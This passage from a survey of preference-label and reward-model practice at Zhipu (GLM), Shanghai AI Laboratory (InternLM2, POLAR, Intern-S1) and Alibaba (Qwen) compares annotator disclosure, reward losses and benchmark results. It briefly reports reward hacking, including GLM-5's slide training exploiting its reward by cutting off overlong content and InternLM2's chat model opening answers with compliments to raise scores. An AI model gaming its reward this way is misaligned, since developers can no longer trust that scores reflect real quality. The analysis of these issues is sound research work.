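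*GLM-4.5* describes its human evaluation in much more detail than its training labels. The team collected 660 prompts: 392 in English, 108 in Chinese and 160 in other languages. For each prompt, a single evaluator saw three models' responses in random order, without their reasoning, and scored them from 0 to 10. Using a single evaluator was meant to limit differences in strictness. GLM-4.5 averaged 8.37 on the Chinese prompts, against 8.05 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and led by only 0.04 on the English ones. Nothing in the report suggests that these scores became training data.

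### GLM-5: three kinds of reward and human writing

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, February 2026) keeps a general reinforcement learning stage but organises it around three goals for the model. The first, "foundational correctness", covers factual errors, faulty logic, clumsy language and failures to follow instructions. The second, "emotional intelligence", covers empathy, insight and a natural style. The third is quality in particular tasks, such as translation, writing and role-play. The report doesn't present these goals as criteria for annotators. Safety, which all three earlier accounts named as a criterion, isn't among them.

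The team use three kinds of reward to pursue these goals. Rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they work only for requirements that a developer can write as a definite check. Outcome reward models give low-variance scores and train efficiently, but are more open to reward hacking. Generative reward models use a language model to produce a score or a structured evaluation. The team consider them harder to exploit but more variable.

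That variability can harm training with a method like GRPO, which the team use in their reasoning stage. Suppose four responses are equally good, but a noisy judge scores them 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, they get the same advantages as responses scored 3, 1, 1 and −1, whose quality does differ. The team blend all three sources because combining the judge with a steadier one should reduce this problem. Again they give no weights and no comparison with a simpler system.

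The main gap is what the outcome reward models were trained on. *GLM-4.5* states that its reward model learned from human preference labels, but *GLM-5* doesn't describe the training data for either kind of reward model. The name "outcome reward model" doesn't show whether Zhipu used preference labels, because other researchers often use it for a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, which needs no such labels. Zhipu may have reused or extended its human comparisons, replaced them with AI labels, or done some of each.

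Rules can also stand in for human judgments of taste. To train GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the team wrote rules based on professional design principles for colour, spacing and typography, and measured the layout of the finished page. They say that constraining the layout brings slides closer to human aesthetic preferences, but the reward they describe contains no human comparisons. The model also found ways to exploit this reward, such as cutting off content that was too long for the page, and the team closed the loopholes in the software that displayed the slides. Human evaluators later preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's 67.5% of the time, but the two models differ in much more than their slide training, so this result can't be attributed entirely to the new reward.

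The most distinctive human contribution to GLM-5's general stage is written responses. The team found that optimising on model-generated responses alone led to recognisably "model-like" prose, often verbose and formulaic, so they added responses by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". It is unclear how these were used. The chat model could imitate the expert's response directly, a generative reward model could use it as a reference when scoring, or it could become the preferred side of a preference pair. Only the last use would produce a preference label, and that label would assume that the expert wrote the better answer. The team don't say who the experts were or how many responses they wrote.

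People did judge some of GLM-5's training responses, but to select SFT data for role-play. The team defined dimensions that included creativity, expressive language and consistency over long dialogues, then used automatic and human filtering. It again worked with outside annotation vendors, this time to develop mathematics and science problems, and judge models or other automatic systems marked the answers right or wrong. The mention of annotation vendors is therefore not evidence of purchased preference labels.

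After general reinforcement learning, GLM-5 goes through a final round of training that uses no reward model. Checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers, and each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the current model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Any human preferences that shaped the general stage therefore reach the finished GLM-5 indirectly, through a teacher that had already learned them.

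Zhipu also reduced the human role in evaluating coding. For GLM-4.5, human experts worked through 52 programming tasks with each model. The new version of that test uses different tasks and is scored without human labelling. *GLM-5* checks the automatic judge for web interfaces against human experts on 130 requirements and reports 94% agreement. The disagreements were mostly about subjective visual quality, so the result gives more support for using the judge to check whether a button works than for using it to make the judgements of taste that preference labels usually record.

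### What appeared, persisted and vanished

| | *ChatGLM-RLHF*, April 2024 | Zeng and colleagues, June 2024 | *GLM-4.5*, August 2025 | *GLM-5*, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human labels | Not disclosed | In-house and third parties, for alignment data as a whole | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Annotators' task | Choose between two responses | Score responses on several dimensions | Compare responses | Not disclosed for preferences |
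| Criteria for annotators | Helpfulness and safety, with explanations | Five named dimensions | Three named examples | Not disclosed for preferences |
| Volume of human preference labels | 221,866 comparisons | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The number of comparisons was the first detail to disappear, within two months, and the next report no longer included information about suppliers. Human comparison was still an explicit part of GLM-4.5's training. The GLM-5 report does not mention it, which may reflect a change of method or only of emphasis, since most of that report is about coding and agents. The newer reports explain the training system better than the 2024 reports did, with details such as prompt categories, types of reward and expert-written anchors, but the facts about annotators are still missing. Zhipu has since released further models, including GLM-5.1, which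 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates to April 2026. The GLM team asks users to cite the February report for the whole GLM-5 series.

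## InternLM2: one reward model with a different instruction for each domain

Shanghai AI Laboratory published *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024, about a week before *ChatGLM-RLHF* appeared. The report describes a family of open models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, which the laboratory built with SenseTime, Fudan University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It explains the preference training in detail, with formulas and settings, but covers the people who supplied the preferences in only a few words.

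The team wanted to fix two problems with RLHF. The first is that preferences conflict, as when the more helpful of two answers is also the more dangerous. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but Cai and colleagues object that every extra reward model adds computation and slows training. The second problem is reward hacking, which they expect to get worse as chat models become more capable.

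InternLM2 uses a method called COOL RLHF, short for "conditional online" RLHF. "Conditional" means that a single reward model receives a different written instruction for each kind of task, and "online" means that training runs in three rounds, with new preference pairs added to the reward model's data along the way.

### Following one query through training

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT chat model, which has already learned to follow instructions, so the team reasoned that the reward model could follow them too. They put a system prompt (an instruction that comes before a conversation) ahead of each preference pair, worded for the pair's domain, and call this a conditional system prompt.

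Suppose a query asks for a four-line poem about rain, and the label marks response A as better than response B. The prompt for poetry might ask for higher scores for imagery and rhythm. (This wording is invented, because the team don't publish theirs.) The reward model processes the prompt, the query and response A, and outputs a score at a special token after the last word. It scores response B the same way, and training raises A's score relative to B's. A pair of algebra solutions goes through the same network with a different prompt, perhaps one about correct reasoning.

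In PPO, the chat model answers a query without any conditional prompt. The training system adds the prompt when it passes the query and response to the reward model, so the other three models never receive it.

| Model in PPO | What it does | Changes during PPO | Receives the conditional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Writes the response | Yes | No |
| Value model | Estimates the expected score | Yes | No |
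| Reference model | Anchors the penalty for drift | No | No |
| Reward model | Scores the response | No | Yes |

Users of the finished model therefore never have to supply the prompt. The chat model has to learn from the scores alone that a poem and a proof need different qualities. The value model has to predict a score that depends on an instruction it never receives, but this is manageable because the query usually makes the domain obvious.

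It is less clear how the method settles conflicts between helpfulness and safety, which often arise within a single query, such as a question about how much of a medicine is dangerous. The reward model can learn to rank the same two answers one way under a helpfulness prompt and the opposite way under a harmlessness prompt, but somebody still has to decide which prompt goes with the query. For a difficult query, that is the most important decision. Cai and colleagues write only that they add "appropriate" prompts, and they don't list the domains or explain how they assigned queries to them.

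A later paper, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), criticises existing multi-reward methods because they often work only for a fixed set of known domains and need costly retraining for new ones. Written prompts might be more flexible than separate networks, since a developer can write another prompt for a new domain. The InternLM2 team report no test of this.

### A loss that concentrates on difficult pairs

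A pair that the reward model already ranks confidently barely changes it, but a dataset with a great many of these easy pairs can still spend much of its influence on comparisons that the model has already learned. Cai and colleagues reduce the contribution of these pairs with a modified loss, adapted from a method called focal loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{\gamma} \log P$$

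Here $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice, $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, and $\gamma$, which the team set to 2, controls how quickly the contribution shrinks. If the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, $P$ is below 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is the ordinary one. If $P$ is 0.9, the bracket is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and its square reduces the loss to 4% of its usual value.

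| $P$ | Ordinary loss | Multiplier | Focal ranking loss | Push on the score gap, ordinary | Push on the score gap, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A thousand pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9 contribute as much to the ordinary loss as about 115 pairs in which it gives 0.4. With the focal version, they contribute as much as about five pairs at 0.4.

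The last two columns give the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair changes the scores. At 0.6 the focal loss is smaller than the ordinary loss, but its slope is steeper because widening the gap also shrinks the multiplier. The slope is steepest just above 0.5, at about 1.19, whereas for a pair in the wrong order it never exceeds 1. As written, the formula therefore gives the most influence to pairs that the reward model only just ranks correctly, an effect that Cai and colleagues don't discuss.

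Whether that is desirable depends on how accurate the labels are. A pair can look difficult because the comparison is subtle or because the annotator made a mistake, and the formula treats both the same way. Annotators often disagree, so a large human-labelled dataset probably contains many doubtful choices. *ChatGLM-RLHF* describes removing ties and cycles before training, but the InternLM2 report describes no equivalent step.

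The team also trained the reward model for one pass through the data to prevent overfitting. This was standard practice, although *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model benchmark that included training experiments, found that another pass can help.

### Keeping the scores between −5 and 5

Like the ChatGLM team, Cai and colleagues had to stop the reward model's scores from wandering. They added a barrier to the loss, which for a score $r$ is

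$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = -\left(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\right)$$

and they multiply it by 0.02 before adding it to the ranking loss. The barrier is lowest at a score of 0 and rises without limit as the score approaches 5 or −5. In between it does very little. Moving a score from 0 to 4 adds only 0.02 to the total loss. At 4.99, however, the barrier pulls the score back with a force of about 2, which is more than the ranking loss can exert on any pair.

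ChatGLM's squared penalty pulls every score toward zero in proportion to its distance from zero, whereas InternLM2's barrier barely affects moderate scores but prevents extreme ones. The InternLM2 team wanted a fixed range because PPO's settings depend on the size of the rewards. Their method updates the reward model repeatedly, and they would have to retune those settings each time if every new version had its own scale.

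InternLM's model card for the released 7B reward model gives example scores for two replies to a question about the model's name. A friendly self-introduction as InternLM2 gets 0.77, while "I have no idea" gets −2.22. That gap implies a 95% chance that an annotator would prefer the introduction. The 20B card gives the same scores to nine decimal places, so at least one of the two cards probably shows another model's output.

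The InternLM2 report doesn't compare results with and without the focal loss or the barrier. XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍* ("Introduction to reward models"), part of the documentation for InternLM's training toolkit, lists a stable score range and less overfitting on easy examples as advantages of the combined loss. The page refers readers to the InternLM2 report, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Up to 2.4 million pairs

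The reward model was trained on "up to 2.4 million binarized preference pairs" covering dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. Unlike many such figures, this one has a clear unit. It isn't comparable to the 221,866 comparisons in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, though it is almost eleven times as large.

"Binarized" suggests that the team converted at least some of the data into pairs from another format, such as scores or rankings. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, so 2.4 million pairs could come from as few as 400,000 such rankings. "Up to" may mean that some versions of the reward model used less data.

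Cai and colleagues also don't claim that people labelled all the pairs, and the model cards show that people didn't. InternLM (2024) uploaded the 20B reward model to Hugging Face on 28 June, three months after the report. On its card, InternLM states that the model was trained on over 2.4 million preference samples, "both human-annotated and AI-synthesized". The 7B card has the same description, and neither card gives the share from each source.

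The human part would be about 240,000 pairs if people labelled a tenth of the data, only slightly more than ChatGLM's dataset, and well above the 1.4 million comparisons Meta reported for Llama 2 if they labelled nine tenths. The report and the cards don't rule out either case. Two years later, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which evaluates the 7B model and four other reward models, repeats the mixed description without giving the human share.

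"AI-synthesized" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model compared two responses and labeled the better one, or that the team built pairs whose better response they knew in advance, for example by pairing a correct solution with one that a model had deliberately spoiled. The training data need not record which method was used, or whether a person or a model made the choice. XTuner's *偏好数据集* ("Preference datasets") requires only three fields for each example: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

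Some of the human judgements came from outside the project. In *Great reward model, what dataset did you use to train?*, a question on Hugging Face, zolicsaki asked whether the developers had used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A member of the InternLM organisation replied that they had used part of that dataset after filtering out toxic and unsafe material, but didn't say how much. Visitors to the site choose their own questions and presumably vote by their own taste, so the human part of the 2.4 million pairs doesn't reflect a single annotation guideline.

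InternLM adds that it used the released reward model in the RLHF training of InternLM2-Chat. The cards don't specify which round's version it released.

### Three rounds, with a fast path and a slow path

PPO keeps producing kinds of response that are missing from the reward model's training data. Cai and colleagues therefore ran PPO in three rounds and updated the reward model in two ways, which they call the fast path and the slow path.

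The fast path repairs specific faults. Suppose that midway through a round, the chat model starts opening every answer with a compliment because this raises its score. After the round, the team identify the pattern and build preference pairs from responses generated early and late in that round, with the response that shows the pattern marked as worse. They then add these pairs to the reward model's training data. The team report that 20 to 100 pairs are enough to substantially suppress one such pattern.

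A hundred pairs make up only about 0.004% of the 2.4 million. The focal loss may help explain why so few could be enough. When a shortcut works, the reward model ranks these pairs in the wrong order, so they keep their full weight, while easy pairs get almost none. The shortcut is also probably simple and consistent, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples. The claim is plausible, but the report contains no measurement to support it. The team don't describe any of the patterns they found or report how often each one appeared before and after the repair.

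The source of the labels on the fast path is also unclear. Cai and colleagues write that "we construct" the pairs, which suggests that the researchers chose the winners themselves. If they built a pair to penalise a known fault, its label is close to a design decision, and perhaps no annotator compared the responses independently.

In the slow path, the team collected responses from the SFT model and from early and late stages of PPO, paired them, and had "professional human annotators" label the pairs. The late-stage responses matter because they have the highest scores, and reward hacking does the most damage there. A reward model trained only on SFT responses would have had little training on such responses.

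Human labelling couldn't keep pace with the training runs. Labels for the current round's responses might arrive too late, so the team started each round with the human preferences they had accumulated on responses from earlier models. For example, if annotators were still comparing round 1 responses when round 2 began, their judgements would first affect the reward model in round 3. Labels on the last round's responses would come too late for the released chat model. The fast path partly made up for the delay, because the researchers could write a small set of corrective pairs without waiting for a full batch of labels. InternLM's later POLAR reward models reduce the need for such labels. *POLAR 7B Base* describes pre-training on synthetic data followed by fine-tuning with "minimal preference data".

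Across the three rounds, the team gathered "thousands of preference patches and online preference data in the Fast Path". This is the only figure for the new data, and it combines corrective pairs with other comparisons and excludes the slow path. The slow path is good evidence that people compared InternLM2's responses, but it doesn't help estimate how many of the 2.4 million pairs people labelled.

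### Before and after RLHF

The team released and tested an SFT version and an RLHF version of each chat model, so outsiders can see what changed between them.

| Benchmark | Who or what judged | 7B, SFT to RLHF | 20B, SFT to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 to 11.3 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
| CompassArena, win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1 to 28.7 | 15.2 to 31.4 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | A judge model | 7.1 to 7.7 | 7.3 to 7.9 |
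| AlignBench, score out of 10 | CritiqueLLM, a judge model | 4.9 to 6.1 | 5.3 to 6.8 |
| IFEval, accuracy in % | Automatic rules | 48.5 to 45.9 | 48.7 to 42.2 |

The gains on the first four benchmarks are large. The 7B model after RLHF outscored the 20B model before RLHF on all four, so preference training raised these scores more than the extra size did. On AlignBench, the 20B model improved in all eight categories, including mathematics, where it rose from 4.28 to 5.38. ChatGLM's 32B model had gained nothing in mathematics on the same benchmark. However, the two sets of AlignBench scores come from different judges. GPT-3.5 scored 5.7 with CritiqueLLM as the judge and 6.08 with GPT-4 as the judge in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, so we can't tell from InternLM2's 6.8 and the ChatGLM model's 6.75 which model was better.

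All four judges are language models. They may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, especially if some of its AI labels came from a similar model, and GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers. Cai and colleagues don't report response lengths or a human evaluation of the chat models. The ChatGLM team reported both, and their human evaluators found a smaller improvement. InternLM2's results are strong evidence that judge models preferred the RLHF versions, but weaker evidence that people would have preferred them by the same margin.

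IFEval needs no judge because a program can check the requirements in its 541 prompts, such as writing in lower case or including a certain keyword. Both models scored lower on it after RLHF. The 7B model's drop of 2.6 points could be chance, but the 20B model's drop of 6.5 points is harder to attribute to chance and left it with the lowest score of the six models in its size group. Cai and colleagues don't mention the drop when they discuss the benchmark. They quote the SFT models' scores and conclude that InternLM2 keeps "a leading position".

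Results on other tests were also mixed. The 20B model's score fell from 40.4 to 32.6 on the code tasks in LongBench, a long-document test, but its average rose from 46.4 to 55.4 on CIBench, which covers data analysis in interactive notebooks. The team had tried to protect existing abilities by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into PPO, but this evidently didn't protect all of them. As with ChatGLM's broken JSON, a single score for a whole response may be too coarse to penalise a missed detail.

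### Whether the conditional prompts made the difference

The benchmark gains from the SFT version to the RLHF version can't be credited to any one change, because the two differ in the preference data, the conditional prompts, the new losses, the three rounds and the choice of the best checkpoint. Cai and colleagues isolate the effect of the prompts in one experiment. They trained the 7B reward model on the same mixture of domains with and without the prompts, then tested it on six public datasets. They call the measure "precision", which presumably means the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gave the preferred response the higher score.

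| Dataset | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic, harmless (base) | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Stanford, Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| PRM800K, mathematics | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

The prompts improved scores on every dataset, substantially on three of them. The gains were smallest on the helpful and harmless conversations, even though the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness motivated the method. UltraRM, another group's reward model, showed this conflict. It scored 75.02 on the first helpful dataset but only 37.02 on the harmless one, so it ranked most of the harmless pairs in the wrong order. InternLM2's reward model scored above 72 on both without prompts, and adding them raised its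 harmlessness score by less than a point. Training on a mixture of data seems to be the main reason it avoided the conflict.

The prompts more likely help by indicating what kind of task the reward model is scoring. A good summary is short and faithful to its source, while a popular Reddit reply may be neither. Without a prompt, the model has to infer the standard from the text. The team doesn't specify whether its training mixture included data from the same public datasets. If it did, a prompt could also identify the dataset and help the model reproduce that dataset's particular patterns.

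The experiment doesn't compare the method with separate reward models trained on the same data, which is the approach it was meant to replace. It also tests only the reward model. *RewardBench 2* warns that the reward model with the highest benchmark score won't necessarily produce the best chat model, and finds that a reward model should come from the same family as the model it trains. InternLM2 meets that condition, since each reward model starts from its own SFT model. But there is no PPO run without the conditional prompts, so their effect on the finished chat model is unknown.

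The public scores for the released reward models don't show the effect of the conditional prompts either, because InternLM left the prompts out "for a fair comparison". It reports 89.5 for the 20B model on the original RewardBench, 86.6 for the 7B and 80.6 for the 1.8B. The model cards don't include the prompts, so people who download the models can't use them the way the team did.

### What is known about the annotators

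Cai and colleagues describe the annotators only as "professional human annotators", which could mean full-time labellers at a data company, contractors, or specialists in subjects such as mathematics and code. They don't disclose how many annotators there were, who employed them, how they were trained or how often they agreed. They describe the preference data as English and Chinese, which suggests that the annotators between them read both languages, although the English pairs may have come largely from public datasets or models.

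The InternLM2 report doesn't disclose its annotation guideline. It gives helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy in multi-step reasoning as examples of preferences the team wanted to reconcile, but these are goals for the reward model, and the report doesn't present them as instructions to annotators. The conditional prompts might have shown part of the guideline, because each one presumably defines what counts as good in its domain. The appendix contains neither these prompts nor any instructions for the human annotators. It does reproduce the instructions for the judge model in MT-Bench, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider.

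## InternLM after 2024: POLAR and Intern-S1

After InternLM2, Shanghai AI Laboratory released two more generations of chat models, InternLM2.5 and InternLM3, but neither seems to have its own technical report. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the laboratory and Fudan University, cites the InternLM2 report for both. InternLM's documentation dates the 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 to 15 January 2025 and highlights its low training cost and optional mode for long reasoning, neither of which concerns preference data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's model card, *internlm3 8b instruct*, includes a system prompt that describes the assistant as helpful and honest, but this is an instruction to the chat model, not an annotation guideline.

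The laboratory's next detailed account of human labels is the July 2025 paper by Dou and colleagues, which introduces a reward model called POLAR (policy discriminative learning). InternLM2's reward model learned from up to 2.4 million preference pairs, whereas POLAR first learns a task that requires no judgement of quality and is trained on human rankings only at the end.

### Learning which model wrote what

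In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the language model writing the responses. POLAR's first stage trains the reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy. Dou and colleagues take the opening of a text and pick two language models at random from a pool. The first model continues the text twice and the second continues it once. One of the first model's continuations becomes the reference, and the reward model has to score the other above the second model's:

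$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre-train}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the opening text, $A_1$ is the reference, $A_2$ is the same model's other continuation and $B_1$ is the second model's continuation. The formula is the usual pairwise loss, but the label records which model wrote each continuation. The team already know this, so the amount of data depends only on computing power.

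The 7B version of POLAR started from an InternLM2.5 model and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. The text came from a pool of 184 models, including 78 checkpoints from InternLM3's training. Almost 99% of the tokens came from base models, which continue text but have had no chat training, so the data at this stage contained few answers to requests.

The argument for using authorship instead of quality starts from the identity behind DPO, which ties a response's reward to how much more likely the ideal chat model is to produce it than the starting model is. A reward model that could recognise the ideal model's writing would therefore give useful rewards. But the identity applies to one target model and one starting model, while pre-training compares arbitrary models. The identity makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that authorship corresponds to quality, since models also differ in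 style in ways that don't make an answer better or worse.

Human rankings supply the missing standard. Annotators put three responses in order, and the best becomes the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(p, A, B) - r(p, A, C)\right)$$

with $A$, $B$ and $C$ running from best to worst. POLAR trains on only one comparison from each ranking, $B$ over $C$, with $A$ as the standard.

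### Scoring answers about "strawberry"

During reinforcement learning, every prompt comes with a reference, and POLAR scores the chat model's new response by how closely it matches that reference. *ChatGLM-RLHF* also used references, but as a baseline for the new response to beat.

Dou and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which language models famously get wrong. The reference gives the correct answer, three, in one short sentence.

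| Response | POLAR-7B's score |
|---|---|
| Repeats the reference word for word | 0.690 |
| Gives the correct answer in slightly different words | −1.341 |
| Spells out the word, counts three and answers three | −6.476 |
| Spells out the word, counts two but answers three | −9.289 |
| Copies the reference's wording but answers two | −9.523 |
| Spells out the word, counts two and answers two | −10.937 |

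If annotators had ranked the answer with the correct count second and the one that copied the reference's wording but gave the wrong number third, the gap of 3.05 between their scores would give a loss of only about 0.05. POLAR-7B evidently does more than match words, because the wrong answer scores lower even though it looks almost identical to the reference.

Style still affects the score a great deal. The answer with correct working scores 5.1 points below the short rewording, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies a preference of more than 99% for the short one, although many readers would prefer to see the working. A response that improves on the reference may therefore lose reward, so choosing the reference is itself a judgement about quality.

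### Who ranked the responses

The fine-tuning set has 150,000 examples, each with one prompt and three responses that annotators ranked from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm. A small share came from users of online chat platforms.

For the public prompts, the team kept the two responses already in the dataset and added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. For the users' prompts, all three responses came from those four models or from the pre-training pool. This account is from the appendix and conflicts with the main text, where a single model generates all three responses. The appendix is much more specific, so it probably describes the actual data. If it does, annotators may often have ranked the newer model's response first, which would have made it the reference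 for comparing the two older responses.

Dou and colleagues describe the annotators as "company staff" with relevant professional expertise, paid at standard salary rates. This is more informative than the InternLM2 report's "professional human annotators". Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute, so the unnamed company may be an outside firm. The paper doesn't report the number of annotators, which subjects they knew, which languages they read or how often they agreed.

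The annotation guideline is also missing. Annotators ordered responses to the public prompts by "preference and adherence to instructions", and the only stated basis for the users' prompts is relative preference. Dou and colleagues don't name safety as a criterion, although many HH-RLHF prompts test it.

The human rankings took very little computing to learn. Fine-tuning the 7B model used about 8 GPU-hours, compared with almost 160,000 for pre-training.

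### How much the pre-training adds

The team tested preference accuracy on RMB, a reward-model benchmark, and on their own set of user prompts. POLAR received the top-ranked response as its reference and was correct if it scored the second-ranked response above the third. The team also ran PPO with each reward model and averaged the chat model's results on 20 benchmarks. InternLM3-8B averaged 56.49 before PPO.

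| Reward model | Preference accuracy | InternLM3-8B after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | 76.3% | 63.18 |
| 7B, no pre-training | 76.5% | 60.76 |
| 7B, no pre-training or references | 70.8% | 59.73 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0% | 62.60 |
| 1.8B, no pre-training | 72.6% | 59.45 |
| 1.8B, no pre-training or references | 63.3% | 57.60 |
| 1.8B, no human fine-tuning | 66.3% | Not reported |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 72.4% | 58.34 |
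| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 66.7% | 58.09 |

At 7B, removing the pre-training didn't reduce average accuracy, so human rankings and references were enough. Removing the fine-tuning on human data from the 1.8B model lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points, which left it no better than InternLM2's reward model but still well above chance.

The abstract highlights much larger leads, of 81.0% to 54.8% on science and technical questions and 85.5% to 57.9% on creative writing. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 84 and 76 questions. As a simple control, the team also scored responses by their similarity to the reference, using an OpenAI embedding model (which turns text into lists of numbers for comparison). This method was 72.9% and 78.1% accurate in the two categories, apparently on slightly different questions. Much of POLAR's lead in these categories therefore seems to come from having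 a good answer to compare against.

The PPO results are better evidence for the pre-training. POLAR-7B produced the highest average score for all four chat models tested. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 47.36 to 56.33 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.49 to 70.47. WorldPM-72B, a reward model about ten times POLAR-7B's size from Alibaba's Qwen team, raised them to 49.64 and 67.15.

POLAR had an advantage in these runs because it had a reference for each of the 1.25 million prompts. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote each reference, and no annotator checked them. The other reward models worked better without the references. Access to the references doesn't explain the whole gain, because supervised training on them left InternLM3-8B at 56.44, no better than before.

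With InternLM3-8B, pre-training accounts for 2.4 points of POLAR-7B's 6.7-point gain. An ordinary reward model trained on the annotators' choices provides a gain of 3.2 points. This figure may understate what the human labels can do, because the ordinary model was trained on "the same preference pairs" as POLAR. If those pairs only compared the second-ranked response with the third-ranked one, the model was never trained on the annotators' first choices.

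Dou and colleagues present POLAR as a way to reduce annotation, but they report no run with fewer than 150,000 rankings. The experiments therefore don't show how many human labels pre-training can replace. Their comparison with other reward models is unreliable. It lists about 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward-8B, but elsewhere the paper gives 80,000 preference pairs for the same model, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 examples.

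### Where Intern-S1 uses POLAR

*Intern-S1* (August 2025), by the Intern-S1 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a 241-billion-parameter model for scientific work with text, images and measurements. The model's final training stage covers more than 1,000 kinds of task at once, with a different source of reward for each group of tasks.

| Kind of task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Chat, creative writing and other open-ended prompts | POLAR-7B, comparing the response with a reference |
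| Mathematics, science and image questions with known answers | CompassVerifier, a model that judges correctness, together with rules |
| Generated puzzles and scientific problems | Automatic checks in InternBootcamp, the laboratory's training environment |
| Following instructions | Automatically verifiable requirements |

Human preference labels therefore affect the rewards directly only for open-ended prompts, and even for these, *Intern-S1* describes no new collection of human labels. The annotators' preferences come from POLAR-7B's fine-tuning data, which the paper describes as 150,000 preference pairs with references. The prompts again come mainly from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with some anonymised user queries, and a randomly chosen leading model wrote each reference. The Intern-S1 Team say they built this dataset "entirely through automated means".

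Intern-S1 writes eight responses to each prompt, and POLAR scores only the final answer in each, not the reasoning before it. Training then teaches the model to imitate responses with a positive advantage and makes the others less likely. The annotators' rankings therefore influence which of its own responses Intern-S1 learns to imitate.

People may also have influenced Intern-S1 earlier in training. For the supervised stage, the team sampled several responses to each query and kept the best by criteria such as accuracy, fluency and safety, but they don't specify whether people or models chose. They built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and in smaller experiments they found starting from a chat-trained model acceptable. If they started from the chat-trained version of Qwen3-235B, Intern-S1 inherited some of Alibaba's preference training.

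The report doesn't isolate POLAR's effect on Intern-S1. Its reinforcement-learning experiments test data filtering and a method for keeping responses varied. The eight general benchmarks, which include MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and IFEval, have answers or requirements that a program can check, so they are a weak measure of the open-ended quality POLAR was meant to improve.

### Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview

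*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the Intern-S1-Pro Team's March report on a model with a trillion parameters, gives less information about rewards. Its post-training section is about keeping reinforcement learning numerically stable at that size. The formula includes a reward $R_i$ for each response, but the team don't say where it comes from, and they mention neither POLAR nor human preference data. They may have kept Intern-S1's arrangement, since the new model was developed from Intern-S1, but the report doesn't confirm this.

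*Intern-S2-Preview* (Intern-S2-Preview Team, August 2026) covers models meant to carry out long scientific tasks with software tools. The introduction describes reinforcement learning "under verifiable objectives" for scientific and general tasks, followed by a stage that combines separately trained reasoning and tool-using models into one. The introduction lists correctness, depth of reasoning and efficiency among the aims, but doesn't mention human preferences. The team used human review when selecting scientific pages for pre-training, but the reviewers judged documents rather than model responses.

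## Qwen and Qwen2: annotators who score, then rank

Alibaba's Qwen team first described its preference training in September 2023, in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which covered models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Annotators scored each response, and the team turned the scores into preference pairs. For Qwen2, ten months later, annotators ranked responses instead, and the team also used several automated methods to produce preference pairs.

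### Two rounds of reward-model training

The Qwen reward model starts as a pretrained Qwen model, apparently the same size as the chat model it will score. It then learns from preference pairs in two rounds.

The first round, preference model pretraining, is a method the team took from Anthropic, and it trains the model on a vast set of pairs. The second round fine-tunes the model on pairs with higher-quality labels. Presumably the first round teaches the model to compare answers in general, so the team can save its more careful labels for responses from its own models.

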